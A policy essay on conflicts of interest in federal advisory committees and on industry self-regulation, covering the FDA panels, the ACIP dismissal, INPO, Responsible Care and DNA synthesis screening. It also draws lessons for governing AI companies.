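*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the reported finances of 1,379 committee members with how they voted. The study covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to Milbank (2016), whose journal published it. Members whose only ties were to the company sponsoring the drug tended to vote in its favour, but members who also had ties to other companies showed no such tendency. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and warned that committees would lose some good people if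 ties were simply counted.

Perhaps a consultant with several clients can risk displeasing one of them, or perhaps several companies seek out the people with the best judgement. Either way, the number of ties is a poor guide to the danger. The finding is also a problem for bodies that include company employees, since a salary from a single firm is about as exclusive as a financial tie can be. If the result extends beyond medicine, it is a reason not to give such members a vote, though less clearly a reason not to hear their views.

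Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research arguing that conflicts had little effect on vote outcomes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because a few members can lean towards a sponsor without changing the majority.

Voting records have limits that a larger sample would not fix. Companies hire consultants who know the field, and perhaps ones who already like their products, so a member might have voted the same way without the money. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper, set out to estimate each member's skill separately from their bias, but such estimates depend on the model's assumptions. Votes also do not show who was right. If the other members were too cautious, a lean towards approval could have improved the advice.

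Comparing votes within a meeting also misses bias when a member with a conflict persuades the whole committee, because everyone then votes the same way. In addition, the FDA had already turned away some of the people with the largest stakes. The studies therefore measure only the conflicts that the agency allowed, and they cannot show what would happen if it stopped screening.

Finally, the agency decides whether to ask for a vote. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the FDA usually followed its committees' recommendations from 2010 to 2021, but it asked fewer committees to vote over that period. When the two disagreed, the agency favoured approval more often than its advisers did. Removing advisers' conflicts of interest would not have prevented those approvals, because the advisers had already recommended against them.

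### The removal of the vaccine committee

Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should receive each vaccine. Its advice has more force than most because laws refer to it. Most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to the patient, and since 1993 it has determined which vaccines the Vaccines for Children programme covers.

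In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee and chose their replacements. He had called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). He had also told senators in January that 97 per cent of its members had conflicts.

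Nobody has found support for that number in the committee's recent records. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) traces it to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Think Global Health traces it to a 2009 audit of disclosure forms that advisers across the CDC filed in 2007, and says that Kennedy's claim concerned omissions on those forms. An omission may conceal a conflict or may just be an oversight.

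Lurie, who led the 2006 study of votes, and Kanter, who published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, wrote the 2025 study with a third researcher. They used the CDC's database of what ACIP members had declared at 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024. The average share of members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8 per cent at the start of that period to 5.0 per cent at the end. From 2016 it averaged 6.2 per cent, or less than one person per meeting. Most of the conflicts involved research funding. Fewer than 1 per cent of members had conflicts that brought them personal income, such as consulting fees, shares and royalties.

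These figures depend on members declaring their interests honestly. They may also overstate the problem, because the database includes past relationships that would not have counted as conflicts at the time of the meeting. The CDC expected members to stay out of discussions and votes on any product in which they had a current stake. According to the CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, the chair asks for declarations at the start of every meeting and again before each vote.

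Kennedy's defenders have better arguments than the 97 per cent figure, including that officials have replaced whole committees before. *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, by Malone and Malone, one of whom Kennedy appointed to ACIP, points out that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed two scientific panels in 2021. Dismissed members sued, claiming that the new panels lacked balance, and a federal court rejected their claims.

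Another argument is that financial forms miss the bias that matters. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, the lawyer Aaron Siri claims that the old members cared about promoting vaccines and hardly at all about their safety. A disclosure database would not show such a shared outlook, just as NSABB's financial forms did not record virologists' interest in publication. The critics of the removal may have outside interests too. The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* notes that the American Academy of Pediatrics, which led the lawsuit against Kennedy, receives money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair.

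One argument against dismissing the ACIP members is that a member with a stake in a vaccine can sit out the vote, so the others need not lose their seats. The dismissed members wrote in JAMA that ACIP had been among the "most stringent and transparent" of federal committees, as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. Medical Economics, reporting on the 2025 study, quotes the view that Kennedy is right to call conflicts important but wrong to think they are common on these committees.

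The way he chose the new members also weakens his case. According to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, the department replaced all 17 members in about two days, without its normal outreach or vetting. Many of the new members had expressed anti-vaccine views. The evidence of financial conflict in the old committee was thin. If that committee leaned too far in favour of vaccines, the department could have added sceptics with relevant expertise as terms expired, instead of dismissing everyone at once.

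### The lawsuit and the suspended committee

On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointments. He also suspended the new committee's votes and the CDC's January cut to the number of vaccines recommended for all children. The government had called ACIP a "purely advisory entity" that the secretary could bypass. Murphy disagreed, because federal law ties insurance and other benefits to the committee's recommendations. He also found that the new committee did not meet the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of balance. Of its 15 members, he wrote, "only six appear to have any meaningful experience in vaccines" (quoted in Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*).

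The government appealed only against the block on the appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges seemed doubtful about the block. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained what gave him the power to block the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Malone and Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* quotes another objection from the transcript, that the statute lets a court postpone an agency's action but these appointments had already taken effect. Another judge asked whether the paediatricians would still have a complaint if the new committee adopted exactly the recommendations they wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. The appeal was still pending in mid-November.

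ACIP has not met since December 2025. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the court that any committee Kennedy appointed would end up back in litigation. Siri supports the removal but finds this unconvincing, because the government never asked to have the order paused during the appeal and could have appointed a new committee at any time. The CDC invited nominations for new members on 30 October. Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, counted three cancelled meetings by mid-November and gave the next meeting dates as 24 to 26 February 2027.

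When ACIP delays recommending a vaccine, patients may have to pay for it themselves. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who had to pay $40 for it because ACIP had not recommended it. For insurance plans that run by the calendar year, a recommendation in December 2026 could require coverage from January 2028, but one in January 2027 might not require it until January 2029. If the committee next meets in February, the later date is more likely.

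Medical societies have published their own recommendations in the meantime. Doctors can follow them, but these recommendations do not trigger the legal duties that depend on ACIP. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called them a "Band-Aid" in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) and said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups that sued, is encouraging qualified experts to apply for the vacant seats before nominations close on 31 December. Those chosen will join a committee with a smaller role in recommending vaccines under a new charter from June.

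### Protection from the appointing official

Disclosure, recusal and waivers protect the public from advisers with a stake in the decision, but they do not protect advisers from the official who appoints them. Kennedy could dismiss the 17 members at will, so he did not have to show that any of them had a conflict or give them a chance to answer the charge. He could cite conflicts as his reason even though his department's database showed very few. An accusation of conflict is especially useful to an official who wants different advice, because it sounds like a defence of the committee's integrity.

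The lawsuit has been a poor substitute for protection against dismissal. The court examined the balance of the new committee, but its order did not reinstate the old members and left the country without a working committee. That outcome does little to deter a secretary who did not want the committee's advice.

A stronger rule would require an ethics official outside the secretary's control to publish a finding on each member accused of a conflict, and would allow dismissal only on the basis of that finding. Fixed, staggered terms would also stop one secretary from choosing every member at once. The objection is that these protections would shelter a committee that industry had captured, and its members might then stay for years. ACIP's history suggests that slower methods can work. The share of its members reporting conflicts fell from more than 40 per cent in 2000 to about 5 per cent before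 Kennedy dismissed anyone.

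## Nuclear and chemical industry bodies, with and without sanctions

In the United States, nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers both began policing themselves after an accident turned the public against the whole industry. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The chemical industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

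Both dealt mainly with accidents, though the chemical programme, Responsible Care, later added security against deliberate attack. A defender of Responsible Care, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that by October 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September, it had a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The main evaluations of Responsible Care measured pollution and accidents, so we can learn little from them about its security work.

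The comparison is still useful, because INPO had ways to hurt a member that ignored it and Responsible Care had almost none.

### How INPO reviews a plant

INPO describes how it works in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 full members. The board consists of chief executives of member companies and INPO's own chief executive, whom the board elects. The companies therefore fund the organisation that inspects them and choose its head. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews INPO's work but can't overrule the board.

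Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the institute has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry. Its visiting teams, which include people from other utilities, watch a plant at work, compare what they see with INPO's written objectives, and present their findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. Field notes from 1985 show that evaluators filled in a separate sheet for each objective, with what they had found and what the plant should do about it.

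In the 1980s INPO also gave each plant an overall rating, with 5 as the lowest, and returned sooner to plants that did badly. It now also monitors every plant's data between visits and sorts plants into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 per cent are in the category that needs the least attention.

INPO shares the ratings with the utilities' chief executives but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees describes a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company's plants had scored. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any one plant could ruin them all. A chief executive with a poor rating therefore had to face peers whose businesses he was endangering.

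Insurance adds a financial penalty, since evaluation results affect what members pay. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a utility-owned mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants, so its policyholders pay for one another's mistakes. They also share liability to the public, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor licensee to contribute if a major accident exhausts the private cover. Reddy argues in a newsletter on insurance and AI that this gave each operator a strong reason to monitor the others.

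The NRC stands behind this system and can fine a company or shut its plant. The two organisations' work is formally linked in one area, staff training. NRC rules require training programmes for plant staff, and INPO runs the board that accredits them. Five members decide each case, drawn from a pool of 16 to 24 people that includes some NRC nominees. Three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. INPO's own board has no such limit on utility executives.

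### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how much private pressure could achieve. Rees describes the case in his book, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave INPO's side in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988.

INPO's evaluators found declining performance in December 1984. They told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they expected their superiors to overturn any strong action. INPO returned a year later, sooner than normal, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO followed up with a special letter. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor's power, Pate met privately with Everett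 and his deputy in Philadelphia. The rating rose to 4 that autumn.

The NRC had similar worries. Its staff criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report, and its chairman met Everett privately in November.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to the company's management without result, then went to the NRC. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), investigators confirmed that operators had at times slept on duty or left the control room area unattended. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

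At Everett's request, INPO assembled a five-person industry panel to help with the recovery. But the company treated the problem as one of bad operators. Pate told the board committee in August that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last because head office hadn't changed. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives in public. His spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO evaluated the plant again that month and put it back in category 5. When its team presented the findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

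The company also refused to let INPO see the records of an internal investigation until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. An INPO manager read the records, which included a seven-inch stack of interview papers, at the company's headquarters in December. Witnesses described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

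In his January letter, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, writing that management believed it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The plant was still shut that October, when NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) put some of the blame on corporate management, as INPO had.

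INPO had diagnosed the trouble correctly more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings did little good. The insurance link doesn't seem to have helped much either. In 1984 NEIL had begun requiring copies of INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover, so it presumably knew about the first five. Only the NRC's closure of the plant forced the company to act, and the NRC closed it because of whistleblowers. Pate's letter then had a large effect, but he sent it to directors whose plant had already been idle for nine months. It's hard to say what the same letter would have achieved in 1986.

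INPO rarely brings in the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that by 2000 INPO had chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a member only twice. The paper quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", whose presence made INPO's advice harder to refuse.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors run far better than they did in 1979. At the end of 2024 the median plant could supply more than 93 per cent of its full output, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were close to record lows. However, emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

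It is difficult to tell how much credit INPO deserves for the industry's improvement, because every utility joined, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and the owners had many reasons of their own to improve. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from a simple scram costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. Any such model depends on a guess about what the utilities would have done without INPO. Rees, who studied the institute closely, thought it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but Place himself says that the utilities deserve most of the credit.

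Meltdowns are also too rare to settle the matter. Roughly 100 American reactors running for 45 years add up to about 4,500 reactor-years. If none of them melted down in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,500 reactor-years, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, today's fleet would have a meltdown about every 16 years. INPO therefore counts smaller failures that might have led to something worse, and wants to halve the number of these "consequential events". In January 2025 it described the goal as "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders can't check because they don't have the plant-by-plant figures.

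### Candour and secrecy

INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that people won't speak frankly to an evaluator if their words may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible. If a shift supervisor admits to a visitor from another utility that his crew ignores procedures, INPO learns something it may not be able to learn any other way. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Companies might not tolerate that much intrusion if the results were public.

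But people living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing in 1986 that the industry's own experts had put the plant in their lowest category. If they had known, Everett would have had to answer to customers and politicians as well as to Pate. Secrecy protected both the supervisor who spoke honestly and the chief executive who didn't listen. INPO could protect supervisors without shielding executives by publishing each plant's overall rating and keeping the interviews private. Companies would then probably begin to argue over every rating, and evaluators might soften them.

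The NRC does its own inspections and publishes reports on them, so the public has never depended on INPO alone. That protection may be getting weaker. The NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2025) describes proposed revisions to the basic inspection programme in response to a new law and an executive order. Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Some of the best evidence about that culture is in INPO's files, which the public can't get even through the Freedom of Information Act, because the Act covers federal agencies and INPO is a private body.

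### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, needed to repair the chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so companies had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

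The codes required companies to organise certain activities but did not set the results they had to achieve. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company graded its own progress on a form signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

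King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's programme worked without sanctions. They matched federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 with data on plant size, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each plant and year, they estimated the emissions expected for its size and branch of the industry. They used the gap between actual and expected emissions to measure how dirty a plant was for its type, and scored each company by the average for its plants.

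Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's poor reputation. From 1990 to 1996 their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 points a year (standard error 0.014). The difference is modest, given that the yearly change in scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

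A second comparison covered total emissions before and after the programme started. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest one possible explanation, that Responsible Care drew the attention of campaigners and officials to the companies outside it.

The evidence that members did worse is not very firm. When the researchers compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that method relies on the few companies that joined or left in those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study also covered only pollution, while some of the codes dealt with other things, such as emergency planning. Its firmer finding was that there was no sign of the programme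 making its members improve faster. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". A company that had signed the same codes as DuPont looked much like DuPont to an outsider, and after an accident it could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself, which tempts each company to leave the effort to the rest.

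### One company's choice

A simple calculation shows why a sanction matters so much. Suppose that complying with a code costs a company *c* a year and spares it an expected loss of *L* from its own accidents, lawsuits and lost trade. If it doesn't comply, the industry body will find out with probability *q* and impose a sanction that costs it *F*. A company that considers only its finances complies when

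*c* < *L* + *qF*.

The safeguard from the first section cost $20 million a year and saved the company itself only $5 million. The company will adopt it only if the expected sanction, *qF*, is more than $15 million. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Sanction | Own saving plus expected sanction | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grades itself, no penalty | 10% | $0 | $5 million | No |
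| Outside inspector, no penalty | 50% | $0 | $5 million | No |
| Company grades itself, fine | 10% | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| Outside inspector, fine | 50% | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Regulator may close the plant | 5% | $400 million | $25 million | Yes |

Inspection achieves nothing in these industries without a penalty, and fines don't work when a company assesses its own compliance. A shutdown is so expensive that even a 5 per cent chance of one is enough to make a company comply.

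Managers don't always calculate this way, since a sanction deters only people who think it might apply to them. At Peach Bottom, Everett's company faced a real risk of closure and still did too little, apparently because its leaders didn't accept that they had a serious problem.

A voluntary body can also raise *F* only so far, because a company can leave if the penalties exceed the value of membership. A utility that left INPO would alarm its insurer and the NRC, so INPO can ask a great deal of its members. A chemical company that left Responsible Care would have lost its place in a trade association and some good publicity.

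### Outside certification after 2005

From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their plants' compliance. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox for directly helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". He also argues there that effective programmes need both impartial checks and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

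Economists have since tested whether the checks affected accidents and emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants belonging to 566 companies between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other companies' plants over the same period, and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made a similar comparison of emissions at 821 plants and found no discernible effect on average.

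This result doesn't prove that certification was useless. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed, and some statistical work suggests that members' plants already had fewer accidents than similar plants before 2005. Still, the findings fit the second row of the table. Auditors made it more likely that someone would notice a company's failings, but the association added little to the consequences for the company. An auditor can also certify that a plant has a proper system for managing waste while the plant still produces as much waste as before.

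### Which of INPO's conditions AI companies share

Several writers have proposed applying lessons from the nuclear industry to AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can be useful in AI too. They address their advice partly to national regulators. INPO was founded four years after the NRC, which opened in 1975 and could already close a plant, so AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* is mistaken in citing INPO as an example of a safety culture that came before regulation.

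Like the nuclear utilities, AI companies are few. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues this from the supply chain, where many steps in making advanced AI depend on one to three companies, while the specialised goods on the nuclear export-control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The AI companies' chief executives could therefore meet in one room, as the utilities' do, and any company that lagged behind would be easy to spot.

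It's less clear that AI companies would suffer together. After a catastrophe involving one company's model, the public might well turn on all of them, and legislators probably would. But unlike the utilities after Three Mile Island, competitors could blame an outside attacker or say that their own safeguards would have stopped the attack.

Competition is a bigger difference. According to King and Lenox, Rees thought that INPO benefited from regulation that limited competition between utilities. A utility in Georgia loses nothing if one in Illinois learns how it maintains its pumps. An AI company that lent its engineers to inspect a rival, or admitted the rival's engineers, would risk its most valuable secrets.

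The nuclear industry now offers a test of this, because start-ups with private investors are designing new kinds of reactor. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO has had to negotiate non-disclosure agreements with some developers before they would talk to it. Most of these firms have never run a reactor, so they may join when they need insurance. But for now, companies that look rather like AI developers are hesitating to join INPO even though a regulator and insurers support it.

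AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC, and they don't share liability for one another's disasters as reactor owners do. Lawfare notes that the companies' existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and proposes adding all three on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises two difficulties with such proposals. Examining an advanced AI model could produce information that is itself important to national security, and companies would be paying for their own supervision, as banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. INPO is also funded by its members, but the NRC's independent inspections are a large part of the reason to trust it.

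The utilities' bargain is also harder to copy for misuse risk. Much of what INPO recommends pays for itself, because a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model brings in no revenue and may annoy legitimate customers, so *L* is small and the sanction has to supply more of the incentive. RAND studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, for lessons on protecting AI systems, and it doubts that self-regulation is adequate when competitive pressure is strong. Sharing lessons is also riskier, because a report on a successful jailbreak, unlike one on a faulty valve, could help someone misuse a model.

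Without a regulator, an AI body would need another way to make membership worth keeping. Insurers or large customers could require membership. Under Ball's scheme, a company that lost its certification would also lose its protection from lawsuits. That would raise *F*, the cost of expulsion, but the same protection would lower *L* for every member. The scheme would also work only if the certifying body were willing to expel an important member.

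## How DNA synthesis companies agreed to screen orders

Companies that make DNA to order have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 to prevent deliberate misuse, and no American law yet requires them to do so. No regulator like the NRC backed their effort. They also were not responding to a disaster like Bhopal, since nobody is known to have killed anyone with mail-order DNA.

### From a text file to a tube of DNA

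A biologist who needs a gene no longer has to extract it from an organism. She types its sequence, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a company's website, and the company builds the molecule and posts it to her. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the federal standards agency, calls the technology fundamental to American biotechnology but warns that someone could misuse it. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and its chemical relative RNA.)

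Laws on dangerous pathogens mostly control who may hold a sample. Someone who can't get a sample might try to have its genes made instead, and HHS (2023) cited this way around existing controls as a reason for its guidance to suppliers. In 2002, scientists showed they could build poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history with that work and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. In 2006, a Guardian journalist had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a flat in London.

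Someone who orders DNA still needs skill and equipment to turn it into a working pathogen. But placing the order is one of the few steps at which a would-be attacker may have to deal with a company that can refuse.

Suppliers screen an order by comparing it with databases of genes from known pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. Neither check is enough by itself. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so many matches pose no danger, and a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a deadly virus. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the process from the point of view of a company that screens orders. When the company finds a worrying sequence, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

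### A protocol written by competitors

The suppliers disagreed at first about how carefully to screen orders. A group of mostly German firms, the International Association Synthetic Biology, drafted a code under which an expert would examine suspicious matches. In 2009 two larger companies, GENEART and DNA2.0, proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list instead. This method was cheaper, and critics feared that it would become the standard for that reason alone.

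That November, GENEART and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron Biotechnology, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its Harmonized Screening Protocol kept a role for human reviewers. In the founding announcement, IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, a GenScript executive argued that real gains in biosecurity depended on companies using the same practices. The protocol has five parts:

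- screening the complete sequence of every gene order against the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and at least one of the large public databases
- screening customers
- keeping records
- refusing suspicious orders and reporting them
- obeying the relevant laws, such as export controls.

A common protocol also protected each of the five companies from being undercut by the other four. It gave them a position to argue from when the US health department published its own draft guidance for the industry about a week later. Biotechnology firms had used voluntary compliance in much the same way in the 1970s.

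The consortium updated the protocol in 2017. IGSC (2018) presented the new text as a way for suppliers to meet the health department's guidance, which had been final for seven years. A third version followed in 2024. The industry and government texts have therefore borrowed from each other, and it's hard to say which side has led.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which had 23 members by 2022, requires suppliers that want to join to show that they can screen orders. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), nobody has to test them again. Gammack, whose company is in the industry, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". A member that let its screening lapse would be breaking a promise to its competitors, but they might never find out.

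Even a consortium that wanted to retest its members would have trouble deciding what counts as a pass. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes an IGSC working group's attempt to build a set of test sequences. This was difficult because biological risks vary so much and experts disagree about which sequences count as dangerous. Two companies can give different answers on a borderline sequence without either having made a mistake. INPO's evaluators had an easier job because most engineers can agree on what counts as a clear failure, such as a reactor operator sleeping on duty.

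### The 80 per cent figure

Writers on biosecurity often say that the consortium's members account for about 80 per cent of the market. The figure dates from the consortium's founding in 2009. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) gave the five founders "an 80% share of the synthetic DNA market". The trade magazine GEN wrote that they produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, which is a different claim because suppliers also sell huge numbers of DNA strands too short to be called genes.

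Neither report explained who had measured the share or how. The figure is now 17 years old. Since then, the consortium has grown, new suppliers have entered the market, and manufacturers have begun selling benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The consortium's share today could be higher or lower than 80 per cent.

Market share is also a poor measure of safety, because an attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen and might need only one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Counting companies makes more sense than counting sales, but a target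 of 80 per cent still leaves many companies for an attacker to try.

Their other goals include what they call strategic ambiguity, which means keeping attackers from working out which suppliers might let an order through. This rules out publishing ratings, although doing so would make sense for INPO. Naming a DNA company with poor screening would put pressure on it, but would also show attackers where to order. Poor performers therefore get some protection from public criticism, and preventing misuse is a better reason for this than sparing companies embarrassment.

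### How screening costs a company business

Screening is expensive, delays some orders, and sometimes means turning away a paying customer. A supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Gammack expects some companies to ignore voluntary guidance when following it would mean giving up guaranteed revenue.

The inequality from the nuclear and chemical cases needs one more term to cover this. A supplier that considers only its finances will screen when

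*c* + *r* < *L* + *qF*,

where *c* is the cost of screening, *r* is the profit it loses to rivals that don't screen, *L* is the loss it avoids by not supplying an attacker, and *qF* is the expected sanction for failing to screen. For a member of the consortium, *q* is small because nobody retests it. *F* is small too, since most customers neither know nor care whether their supplier belongs. That leaves *L*. A company whose product turned up in an attack would probably be ruined, but the chance in any one year is so low that *L* may not cover the cost.

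A law that applied to every supplier would both raise *F* and bring *r* close to zero, which explains why companies that already screen have been asking for one.

The companies' support is evidence that the rules are workable, but it calls for some caution. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry backing as one reason the issue has gained momentum in Washington, and regulatory capture as one of the dangers. For instance, a rule could be designed around software that large suppliers already own and small ones would have to buy. Hopkins also recommends expanding the American industry of outside screening firms, which would then have a commercial interest in how much screening the law required.

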